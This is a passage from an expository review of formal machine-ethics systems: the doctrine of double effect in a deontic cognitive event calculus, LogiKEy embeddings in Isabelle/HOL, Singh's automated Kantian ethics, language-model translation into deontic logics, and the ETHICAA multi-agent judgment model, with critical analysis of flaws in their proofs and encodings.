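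Dyoub and colleagues ran the learner on a small set of stored examples and left testing in real conversations to future work. Such a test would need a way to recognise when a sentence exploits emotions or spreads a false belief. In the stored examples, the trainer supplies these facts along with the verdict, much as the input to Pereira and Saptawijaya's first program already labelled killings as intentional.

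## Double effect in a logic of beliefs and intentions

HERA lists what an agent intends, and Berreby and colleagues' program infers it from causal links, but neither can represent what anybody knows or believes. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) encode double effect in a richer logic, with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They check the doctrine's clauses with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. Both worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research.

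They chose double effect partly because it depends on intentions as well as outcomes. They also cite experiments in which people's judgments about trolley cases followed the principle regardless of their background, and note that criminal law usually requires a malicious intention.

### Why belief needs its own operator

Words like "and" and "not" are truth-functional, which means the truth of a sentence formed with them depends only on the truth of its parts. Belief isn't truth-functional, because if it were, anyone who believed one true statement would believe every true statement.

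A programmer might instead treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate of first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, properties and words like "all" and "some". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show that this fails too. Suppose agent a knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns the knife, but a doesn't know that Moe is the killer:

K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))
¬K(a, Killer(Moe))
Moe = owner(knife)

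First-order logic lets us replace a name with any other name for the same thing. If we replace "owner(knife)" with "Moe" in the top line, we get K(a, Killer(Moe)), which contradicts the middle line, even though all three statements could be true together. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could prove any action permissible.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord raise this objection against the logic programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya and of Berreby and colleagues. Those programs don't represent knowledge, so the contradiction doesn't arise in them, but it would if someone extended them in the obvious way to cases where the verdict depends on what a person knows.

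### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, adds operators for mental states and duties to the event calculus. The main ones are:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | agent a knows at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | if φ holds, a ought at t to see to it that χ |

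The operators can be nested, so an encoder can write that a nurse believes a patient knows something. The obligation operator includes a condition, φ, because the simpler operator of standard deontic logic leads to contradictions.

Rules of inference give the operators their meaning. For example, if an agent knows something, it is true, and agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this is an idealisation, which suits organisations better than people. The most important rule for double effect turns duties into intentions. If an agent believes that φ holds, believes that it therefore ought to see to χ, and actually has that duty, then it intends χ. The rule therefore excludes agents that recognise their duty and ignore it.

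General-purpose provers don't come with these rules, so Govindarajulu wrote a special one, ShadowProver. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe its method, which they call shadowing:

1. Replace every statement that begins with a mental or moral operator by a single symbol.
2. Give the result to an ordinary first-order prover.
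3. If it finds no proof, use the rules for the operators to derive new statements, and start again.

In the knife example, the prover would treat K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) as a single symbol with no internal parts, so it couldn't substitute Moe's name for owner(knife). As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that the method is sound and complete.

### The clauses

An action has effects, which are the fluents it starts or ends. A function μ gives each fluent a utility at each time, and the program looks ahead to a time limit H, the horizon. Γ is the set of premises, σ is the situation, and α is the type of action. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ that it is not. An action complies with double effect if these conditions hold:

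| Clause | Plain meaning | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden. | Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | The good outweighs the bad by more than a threshold γ. | Γ ⊢ (sum of μ(f, y) over fluents started − sum of μ(f, y) over fluents ended, added up for every time y from t+1 to H) > γ |
| F3a | The agent intends something good. | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for some good f that the action starts, or Γ ⊢ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for some bad f that it ends |
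| F3b | The agent intends nothing bad. | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y)) for every bad f that the action starts, and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y)) for every good f that it ends |
| F4 | Nothing bad is a means to something good. | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every bad f and good g, with similar conditions for fluents that do not hold |

The published version of F1 has an extra negation in front of O, so a forbidden action would pass and an action that is provably not forbidden would fail.

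F2 adds up utilities over time, so a harm counts for more the longer it lasts. F3a also requires F2 to hold when the program ignores all good effects except the good that the agent aims at, which must therefore justify the harm by itself. HERA's version is more lenient because its sum includes benefits that the agent didn't intend.

F3b passes an agent unless the program can prove a bad intention, so a malicious agent passes if the encoder leaves its malice out of Γ.

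F4 uses a new operator, ▷, for "is a means to". HERA tests for means by making the harm false. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead remove the things involved in the harm. The program deletes every premise that mentions them and checks whether the later good effect still occurs. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. (The printed formula deletes the wrong premises, but the text makes the intention clear.)

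In the footbridge case, this test avoids the problem of closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists among the main criticisms of the principle. Someone encoding the case can separate the man's death from the landing of his body, but both involve the man, and the trolley doesn't stop without him.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede, however, that the test becomes unintuitive when the same object is involved in both the good and the bad effect, as often happens in medicine. Suppose a drug nauseates a patient for a day and then cures her. If the program deletes every premise about the patient, it can no longer derive her cure. The nausea therefore counts as a means to the cure, and F4 forbids the treatment.

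The informal version also has a fifth clause, which earlier formal treatments had left out. If an action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it didn't have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this clause for later because it requires reasoning about what the agent would do in other circumstances.

### Two trolley simulations

They tested F1 to F4 on two cases from a set of 19 that psychologists had used with human subjects. In both, a trolley is running along track 1 towards two people, at positions 4 and 5. In the first case, the agent can divert it at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push the third person onto position 3 of track 1, which stops the trolley and kills him. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

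The encoder also enters a duty to save the two people. The rule about duties then yields an intention to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive the duty from something more basic, but they note that the experimenters also told their human subjects to save the two people.

| | Divert the trolley | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the encoding | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
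| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F4 | holds (0.49 s) | fails (0.055 s) |

The program calculates F2 from the simulations. Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases took another 0.57 seconds in total. Both actions passed these clauses, so the push fails only because of F4.

This result weakens the case for the richer logic, at least for these scenarios. Only clause F4 separates the two actions, and it contains no operator for belief, intention or duty. It tests what depends on what, as in HERA and in Pereira and Saptawijaya's later program. The operators for mental states would matter if two agents performed the same act with different aims, but neither simulation includes such a pair.

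Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the principle. That holds for F3b and F4, which then cover more effects, but a longer horizon can make F2 easier to satisfy. The trolley moves one position per time step, so by time 3 nobody has died or been saved. Diverting the trolley therefore has a net utility of 0 and fails F2 with a horizon of 3, but passes with a longer one.

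### Triple effect

In the loop case, F4 forbids diverting the trolley, since the five would die if the man were not on the side track. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect permits it, because the agent doesn't act in order to hit him.

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's terms, triple effect is double effect without F4. They write that their version of double effect "subsumes" triple effect, which is right in the sense that any action that passes all the clauses also passes the shorter list. But the shorter list also permits pushing the man off the bridge, which failed only F4, whereas Kamm wanted to permit the loop and still forbid the push.

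The agent's intentions come only from its duty to save people, so the program never infers that somebody who pushes a man in front of a trolley intends the trolley to hit him. A rule that agents intend whatever means they use would fix this, but it would also forbid diverting the trolley in the loop. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program forbids the push and permits the diversion by checking whether the agent put the man on the track. The Rensselaer group returned to the subject in a 2018 paper, *Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect* (RAIR Lab, 2022).

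### Building a system or checking one

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say a designer can either build a logic-based system that follows the clauses from the start or add the clauses as a separate layer that checks an existing system, whatever its architecture.

The second use needs information about the system's internals. For example, two self-driving cars might each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with double effect, although both have the same utilities and options and take the same action. The checker therefore has to know at least what the system intends and which actions are forbidden to it. It can't verify a complete black box, and asking the system about its intentions would work only if the system answered honestly.

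The checker also cannot calculate intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they don't expect to succeed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think intentions depend at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, but they leave open how the two combine. They also assume that the utility function exists, although they acknowledge arguments that it would be very hard for a machine to learn one.

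They sketch how the check might work for two kinds of system. The first is a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. The goal provides the intention, and an effect counts as a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. This definition needs more work because it misses the simplest case, in which a single action requires the harm and produces the good, and includes cases where the two actions are unrelated.

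The second is a partially observable Markov decision process, a common model of an agent that maximises reward without full knowledge of its surroundings. The agent's only aim is reward, so the designer would have to add goals for the checker to treat as intentions. The designer would also have to break each state into separate facts so that the checker could distinguish good effects from bad ones.

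### Proof search and the missing clause

No program can determine for every first-order statement whether it follows from given premises. A good prover eventually finds a proof if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't. This matters especially for F1 and F3b, which require that no proof exists. The program has to stop searching at some point and assume there is no proof, so a short time limit could let it approve an agent that intends harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are cautiously optimistic, because people who verify software face the same difficulty and still get useful results. They suggest a library of common proof patterns to speed up the search.

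The clause about the reluctant agent makes the proof search harder. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord divide the clause into two parts: the agent desires a different situation, and it believes that it would not perform the action in such a situation. The first part took about 0.78 seconds to prove and the second about 8.4 seconds.

To prove "if φ were true, ψ would be true", the program searches its premises for a subset that is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ. In the worst case, it has to try every subset, and 15 premises have 32,768 subsets. On 16 small test problems, proving a true counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average and 11 at most. Attempts to prove an absurd one averaged nearly 20 seconds, mainly because the prover ran until its time limit.

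The definition is also too permissive. One test problem has the premises that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. By dropping the premise about Socrates, the program can prove that if he were not mortal, he would not be human. But it could just as well drop the premise about all humans and prove that he would still be human. Similarly, a proof that the agent would not perform the harmful action in a better situation doesn't rule out a proof that it would.

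The clause also does little to test the agent's attitude. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive it from general axioms, including one that agents outside a dilemma will choose an action with only good effects. An agent who enjoys the harm would satisfy the clause as easily as one who regrets it, unless the encoder gave them different axioms.

### Self-sacrifice and uncertainty

Under F4, an agent may not throw itself in front of the trolley to save others, because its own death would be the means. *Beyond the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) adds an exception for cases in which the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself. This requires the agent to recognize itself as the one affected. A robot that knows robot 7 will be destroyed, but doesn't know that it is robot 7, isn't knowingly sacrificing itself. The simplified logic for which Govindarajulu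 and colleagues published their proof method in 2019 can't yet express the difference between a robot's belief about robot 7 and its belief about itself.

The first two clauses of the revised principle also refer to the agent's beliefs, requiring it to believe that the action is not forbidden and that it does enough good. Beliefs therefore affect the verdict, unlike in the trolley simulations, but the principle becomes more lenient toward badly informed agents. A robot that greatly overestimates the benefits of an action can satisfy the second clause.

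These beliefs have no degrees of strength. As a first step towards handling uncertainty, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give beliefs five grades in *Strength Factors* (2017): acceptable, some presumption in favour, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. They prefer words to numbers because many people misunderstand probabilities. The program compares statements by probability where it can, and otherwise by how easy they are to prove or how much the premises would have to change before the statements could be proved.

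A conclusion gets the grade of its weakest premise, however many premises there are. This rule is simple but can make an agent overconfident. If ten independent statements each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%, but an agent that believes each one beyond reasonable doubt would believe the combination just as strongly. The agent could badly underestimate the risk of an action that is safe only if all ten statements are true.

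## LogiKEy and automated Kantian ethics: moral theories in a theorem prover

Govindarajulu had to write a special prover for his logic of beliefs and duties. Changing the logic therefore takes a lot of work, and logicians still disagree about which logic of obligation is best. LogiKEy, short for Logic and Knowledge Engineering, is a method for trying out different logics without writing new provers. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes how to define a logic of obligation inside a more expressive logic that already has good provers.

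### Three layers in one language

LogiKEy has three layers. The first contains a logic or a combination of logics, the second contains an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and the third is an application, such as a smart home that checks its actions against data protection law. Each layer builds on the previous one, but users who find a problem in a later layer can go back and change any earlier one, including the logic. Most other frameworks use a fixed logic.

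All three layers use higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties and functions as well as about all objects. The main tool is Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof a person writes. Isabelle can also pass a step to automatic provers, and its model finder Nitpick searches for countermodels, cases where the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. A countermodel establishes that no proof exists, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's checker could only assume after a time limit.

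As with first-order logic, no program can settle every question in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that an easy problem usually stays easy after translation, because Isabelle passes it to solvers that specialise in such problems. They also report that in a master's thesis on a logic of agency, the model finder Nitpick never responded, because it looks only for finite models and that logic needs infinite ones.

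### Embedding one operator

Modal logics, which include most logics of obligation, evaluate statements at possible worlds, or ways things could be. A statement may be true at one world and false at another. LogiKEy therefore represents a statement φ as a function that takes a world and returns true or false, and φ v means that φ is true at world v. R w v means that v is possible from the standpoint of w. The operator ◇, "possibly", then has this definition:

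◇ := λφ. λw. ∃v. (R w v ∧ φ v)

The λs mark the inputs. Given a statement φ and a world w, the function returns true if φ is true at some world v that is possible from w. To check whether ◇p holds everywhere, Isabelle replaces ◇ by its definition and gets ∀w. ∃v. (R w v ∧ p v), an ordinary statement with no modal operator. The user can keep writing ◇p without having to see the expanded version. This technique is called a semantic embedding because it encodes the meaning of the operators directly instead of listing proof rules for them.

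Standard deontic logic, the simplest logic of obligation, works in the same way. R w v now means that v is ideal from the standpoint of w, and something is obligatory if it is true at every ideal world:

O := λφ. λw. ∀v. (R w v → φ v)

Standard deontic logic also requires every possible world to have at least one world that is ideal relative to it. Nothing can therefore be both obligatory and forbidden, a principle called axiom D.

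An embedding can misrepresent the logic it encodes. Benzmüller and colleagues therefore ask for a proof that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. They supplied such proofs on paper, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) automates the proof for first-order modal logic.

### Data that nobody should have processed

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when somebody violates another obligation. Benzmüller and colleagues found an example in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal data:

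1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them, because of an agreement with the customer.
4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The third rule comes from outside the regulation. The four statements are plainly consistent, and anybody can see that the company should erase the data. Without the condition that the regulation covers the data, the version in standard deontic logic is:

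O lawful
¬lawful → O erase
O(lawful → ¬erase)
¬lawful

The second and fourth lines imply O erase. Every ideal world is lawful (line 1), and the company keeps the data in every lawful ideal world (line 3), so O ¬erase follows too. But at least one ideal world must exist, and the company cannot both erase and keep the data there. Isabelle derives the contradiction within a few milliseconds. Benzmüller and colleagues then use Isabelle to prove that there is an obligation to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case.

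Giving up axiom D would not help, because the printed proof about Mary does not use it. Without the axiom, there may be no ideal worlds, and then every statement is trivially true at all of them.

The remedy is a conditional operator. System E, devised by the logician Lennart Åqvist, ranks worlds from better to worse. In it, ○(ψ/φ), "given φ, ψ is obligatory", is true if ψ holds at all the best worlds where φ holds. The rules become ○(lawful), ○(erase / ¬lawful) and ○(¬erase / lawful). All three are true if the best worlds are those where the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, the next best are those where it processes them unlawfully and erases them, and the rest are worse. Nitpick finds a model of the rules and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary. Embedding system E takes about 30 lines of code.

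To get sensible advice from system E, however, the user has to mention the violation in the question. If the user asks whether the company should erase Peter's data, without adding a condition, the rules imply that it should keep them, because in the best worlds the company never broke the law. Benzmüller and colleagues used standard deontic logic to test whether the company should erase the data and whether it should keep them, but their printed test of system E includes neither question. LogiKEy also includes a conditional logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which has separate operators for what ought ideally to happen and what ought to happen as things stand.

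### Gewirth's argument for rights

The larger test of the method is an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. He held that anybody who acts for a purpose must, to avoid contradicting themselves, accept that everyone who does so has rights to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded these steps:

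1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Everyone who acts for purposes has this right.

They combined Carmo and Jones's logic with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" because Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view. They defined a person's right to something as other people's duty not to interfere with that person's having it.

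Isabelle could verify the argument only with added premises. One is that every purposive agent is essentially a purposive agent, which allows agents to recognise each other as such. Another is a stronger form of Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", under which whatever ought to be so also ought to be possible. A third links interference to possibility, and a fourth links goodness to obligation. With these premises, a laptop checks the whole proof in under a second.

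Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the issues they found as minor, but the premise about goodness carries much of the argument. For every agent a and state of affairs φ, it says:

◇φ → ○(φ / it is a priori that φ is good for a)

One premise is that if φ is by definition good for a, and φ is possible, then φ ought to be so. Isabelle uses this premise to derive from step 4 that I ought to have freedom and well-being. It then infers that my having them ought to be possible, that nobody ought to interfere, and that I therefore have a right to them. Critics have often objected to this part of Gewirth's argument because needing something doesn't seem to give anyone a right to it. The "ought" in the premise also isn't relative to any person, so if my well-being ought to be so, it ought to be so for everybody.

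The annotated proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, defends the premise as the weakest that would suffice, since it covers only goods that an agent holds to be good almost by definition. The file contains a weaker conclusion, in which each agent claims the right for itself, and a stronger one, in which each agent also grants it to every other agent. The proof of the stronger conclusion applies the premise about goodness, from one agent's standpoint, to another agent's good. An egoist would deny that premise, so the step from "I" to "everyone" is less purely logical than Gewirth wanted, at least in this encoding.

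The premise about interference is also stronger than it looks. Under this premise, somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is impossible. Taken literally, the premise implies that if an illness makes well-being impossible for a person, someone is interfering with them.

The same tools can test other moral arguments. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes a simplified version of Derek Parfit's argument for the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. It uses Isabelle to examine one proposed way to avoid this conclusion, denying that "better than" is transitive.

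### Kant's universal law as an axiom

Lavanya Singh used LogiKEy's version of Carmo and Jones's logic to automate Kant's formula of universal law, which tests whether everyone could act on a maxim. The system comes from Singh's bachelor's thesis at Harvard, and the paper about it won the Best Paper Award at KI 2022, the German conference on AI. Lindner and Bentzen had already encoded another of Kant's formulas, about treating people as ends, in HERA.

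Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wanted an encoding that Kant scholars would accept, so she followed the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard reads Kant as saying that a maxim is wrong if it would defeat its own goal when everyone followed it. On an older reading, a maxim is wrong if it becomes impossible when everyone follows it. That rules out false promises, which need a practice of promising, but not killing, which is always possible. Korsgaard's example is a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Her goal requires her to be alive, but if all mothers did the same, her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

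Singh's definitions are short:

| Term | Formal version | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim | M = (C, A, G) | In circumstances C, do act A for goal G. |
| Willing | C → A(s) | If the circumstances hold, person s does the act. |
| Effective | will(M, s) ↔ G | The goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim. |
| Not universalisable | at every world, (∀p. will(M, p)) → ¬effective(M, s) | Wherever everybody wills the maxim, it is not effective. |
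| Universal law | well-formed and not universalisable → prohibited | A proper maxim that fails the test is wrong. |

The whole addition to the base logic, including the new axiom, is about 100 lines of code. Nitpick finds a countermodel to the axiom in the base logic, so the base logic does not already imply it. Nitpick also finds a model of the logic with the axiom added, so the extended logic is consistent.

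In a world where everybody wills the maxim, s does too, so "effective" there means that the goal comes about. The test therefore checks whether the goal fails in every world where everyone follows the maxim. It rules out some harmless maxims, such as going to the beach at six in the morning to have it to oneself, because if everyone did that, nobody would be alone there. Kantians know this difficulty well and usually answer it by describing the maxim differently.

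### Badly formed maxims

An earlier version of the axiom covered all maxims, and Singh found that it made the logic inconsistent. She then excluded maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She considers this a small philosophical discovery made with the machine's help, because such a maxim can't guide action and the literature hadn't discussed the point.

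The breakfast example doesn't seem to cause the contradiction, though. In some worlds everyone eats breakfast and the maxim's goal comes about. The maxim is therefore universalisable by Singh's definition, so the axiom wouldn't prohibit it even without the exclusion. The contradiction must come from other maxims, perhaps ones with impossible circumstances.

The formal condition also excludes far more than Singh's explanation suggests. A maxim is well-formed for a person s if this holds at every world:

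¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A(s))

Singh explains the formula as meaning that the circumstances don't contain the goal or the act. But "if C then G" is false at a world only when C is true there and G is false. The formula therefore requires that, at every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is not achieved and s does not do the act. Singh's intended meaning requires only *some* world where C holds without G, and some world where C holds without A(s).

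This means that if the circumstances hold everywhere and s never acts, s doesn't will the maxim at any world, so there is no world where everybody wills it. The test for a maxim that is not universalisable applies only to such worlds, so it is met automatically. The axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim, whatever its content. Nitpick's published countermodel to the axiom in the base logic has this form, with one world, one person, a true circumstance, and a false act and goal.

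### Why lying comes out as prohibited

Singh's argument against lying is persuasive on paper. A lie, as she defines it, is a maxim of knowingly saying something false where the goal requires that somebody believe it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose everybody wills the maxim. The circumstances hold, so everybody utters the falsehood.
2. If everybody utters a falsehood, nobody believes it.
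3. The goal requires that somebody believe it, so the goal fails.
4. The maxim is therefore not effective when everybody wills it, so it is not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits it.

Step 2, Singh's "convention of trust", is the only part of the argument that connects everyone's lying with the failure of the lie. She calls this assumption uncontroversial, and most people would probably accept it, at least for a falsehood that everyone tells in the same circumstances.

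The proof that Isabelle accepted uses neither the definition of a lie nor the convention of trust. Isabelle lists the facts each proof uses, which Singh presents as an advantage of the system. For lying, the list contains the form of the maxim, its being well-formed, the assumption that the circumstances hold, and the universal law axiom. Well-formedness already implies that the goal fails, so the proof needs nothing about belief. The same proof would therefore show that a well-formed maxim about an unrelated act, such as feeding a cat, is prohibited.

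This looks repairable. With the weaker condition that Singh's explanation describes, the four steps above follow from her other definitions, and the convention of trust becomes necessary. Someone would have to check that the revised axiom is consistent, since it would cover many more maxims.

### Jokes and the murderer at the door

Critics of Kant say that his ban on lying also forbids jokes that involve telling a false story. Korsgaard answers that a joke aims to amuse and doesn't depend on anyone believing it. Singh encodes a joke as saying something false for a goal that doesn't require belief, and uses Isabelle to prove that joking is permissible.

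This result can't come from the universal law axiom, because the axiom only yields prohibitions and the proof doesn't cite it. The axiom prohibits the joke too, since Singh assumes that the maxim is well-formed. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", as it usually does in deontic logic, her assumptions about the joke are inconsistent with the axiom. The result probably comes from well-formedness again. Well-formedness makes the goal false at every world, and a goal that is never achieved trivially implies anything, including that somebody believes the story. By the definition of a joke, this implication is false, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them.

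The other dilemma, an old problem for Kantians, is whether to lie to a murderer. Bill comes to the door looking for Sara, whom he intends to murder, and Sara is at home. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them, so the formula seems to forbid the lie that would save her. Korsgaard points out that Bill has to hide his intention, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar. He assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers they recognised. Korsgaard accepts that this defence fails if the murderer announces his plan, and thinks one should then refuse to answer.

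Singh turns this into three common-sense assumptions:

- Bill believes the lie and so leaves Sara alone.
- People don't believe a statement if they think it is a lie.
- When a maxim is universal, people expect each other to follow it.

Isabelle then proves that the lie is permissible without using any of these assumptions. The proof requires only that Bill's own maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door. Singh remarks in the code that the assumptions go unused because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

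But failing to derive a prohibition doesn't show that an act is permissible. The proof does reach "permissible", but it would do so even without Korsgaard's claims about what Bill believes, so it doesn't support her solution. A better test would be to add the three assumptions to a working version of the axiom and use Nitpick to look for a world in which everybody lies to disguised murderers and Bill still believes the lie. The next step would be to remove the assumption about Bill's ignorance and check whether the verdict changes.

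### Eight tests

Singh also wrote tests to check how faithful an encoding is to Kant. She ran them on three systems: the base logic without any Kantian axiom, a 1976 formalisation by the philosopher Moshe Kroy that she encoded in Isabelle, and her own formalisation.

| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the base logic | no | yes | yes |
| What is obligatory for one person is obligatory for all | no | yes | yes |
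| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| Duties to do A and to do B amount to a duty to do both | no | no | yes |
| Acts that not everyone could do are prohibited | no | no | yes |
| The system represents maxims as well as acts | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as promising | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | no | no | yes |

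The base logic passes none of the eight tests and fails the first by definition. Kroy's version passes two, and Singh's passes all eight. Singh checked her encoding against the tests while developing it, so the perfect score shows that she met her own specification but isn't independent evidence that her system is better.

No test on the list checks whether a harmless maxim is permitted. A system that prohibited everything could easily pass the last two. Tests with ordinary cases, such as borrowing money and paying it back, would have been useful and would probably have exposed the problem with well-formedness.

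### Tailored maxims

Even if the axiom and the proofs were correct, a person could still try to get round the test with a very specific maxim, such as "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". So few people are called John Doe that the lie would still work if everyone followed the maxim. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection.

Singh replies that a person's name isn't morally relevant and so doesn't belong in the circumstances. She concedes that this requires an account of which circumstances are relevant, which she doesn't have, and lists this as a limitation of her system. She suggests that later work could find rules of thumb for moral relevance or learn maxims from data.

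The objection applies to respectable uses of the formula too. Singh mentions a man whose maxim is to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics say this fails the test because if all men did so, there would be no more children. Kantians answer that his real maxim is to marry a man when he loves him, which everyone could follow. That description is surely better, but people choose it partly because they already know which verdict is right. Korsgaard's change from "lying" to "lying to a liar" has the same effect. The encoder chooses the maxim before the prover starts, and turning a real situation into a maxim remains an open problem for the system.

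In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to avoid tailoring by defining a maxim as only an act and a purpose, without circumstances. A fixed procedure then universalises the maxim by replacing names with variables. For example, Karli's maxim of making a false promise to Jan to get travel money becomes a law that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. This removes John Doe, but an encoder can still tailor the description of the act or the purpose. Leaving out circumstances also makes it hard to express Korsgaard's answer about the murderer, which depends on what the murderer knows.

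Olson's logic has an operator for causes, which Singh's lacks. In Singh's system, a maxim counts as effective if the goal and the willing merely occur together. In Olson's, Karli must will that her promise causes her to get the money. When she also wills the universal law, she wills that the promise doesn't get her the money, because nobody would believe her. Olson proves by hand that this contradiction makes the maxim impermissible.

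The proof assumes that people believe promises to repay only if *nobody* makes false ones. Karli's own false promise is then enough to destroy that belief, so the contradiction follows from her maxim without universalising it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic would need quantifiers such as "most" to express this. With such a quantifier, universalising the maxim would matter, because one false promise would do little harm but the practice would end if everyone made them.

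### LogiKEy with language models

Recent work treats the choice of logic as an experimental variable. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had two older language models, GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, translate short arguments into four logics for Isabelle to check. They wrote or adapted 103 arguments, 47 of them with patterns typical of bioethics. In one, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple life-saving treatment. The explanation is that the patient is confused, so the refusal isn't autonomous. The reason to respect it therefore lapses, while the reason to treat remains. If Isabelle can't complete a proof, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

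GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, the logic that failed on Peter's data, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). The two conditional logics handle broken duties better, but badly formed translations were a bigger problem for them. First-order logic had fewer syntax errors and worked best for common-sense reasoning, but both models produced fewer valid explanations with it overall. A simple logic may therefore be a good choice for a system that has to write its own formulas, if nobody in the scenario has already broken a rule.

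Success here means that the conclusion follows from the premises and the explanation, which the language model may have rewritten. Farjami and colleagues check that the premises are consistent, which excludes proofs like the one about Mary, but the model can still complete a proof by adding a false moral claim. For example, if it added that doctors should treat every patient with a fever, the conclusion about the confused patient would follow, but the claim would also imply that doctors should treat a clear-headed patient with a fever who refused.

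*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) analyses the kinds of obligation and possibility in the EU's AI law, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes LogiKEy's use with students.

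## ETHICAA: agents that judge one another

Most ethical reasoners work out what one agent may do and treat everyone else as part of its environment. An agent that trades or shares tasks with other programs also has to decide which of them to deal with, and they may follow different principles or none at all. ETHICAA, a project of the French National Research Agency, developed a model for such agents. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a single procedure for choosing an agent's own actions and judging those of others. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) states that the long-term aim is an indicator of trust, since others may trust an agent that acts ethically.

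### From a situation to the right action

The agents are BDI agents, which means that the programmer describes them in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Judgment takes four steps:

1. **Awareness.** The agent turns the state of the world into beliefs, such as "Paul is poor", and desires.
2. **Evaluation.** Every action has conditions and consequences. An action is possible if the agent believes that its conditions hold. It is desirable if the agent desires either the action or one of its consequences.
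3. **Goodness.** The agent's values and moral rules determine which actions are moral and which are immoral.
4. **Rightness.** Ethical principles combine what is possible, desirable and moral, and an order of preference among the principles selects the right action.

The third step uses two kinds of statement:

⟨⟨give(x), {poor(x)}⟩, generosity⟩
⟨{human(x)}, ⟨kill(x), _⟩, immoral⟩

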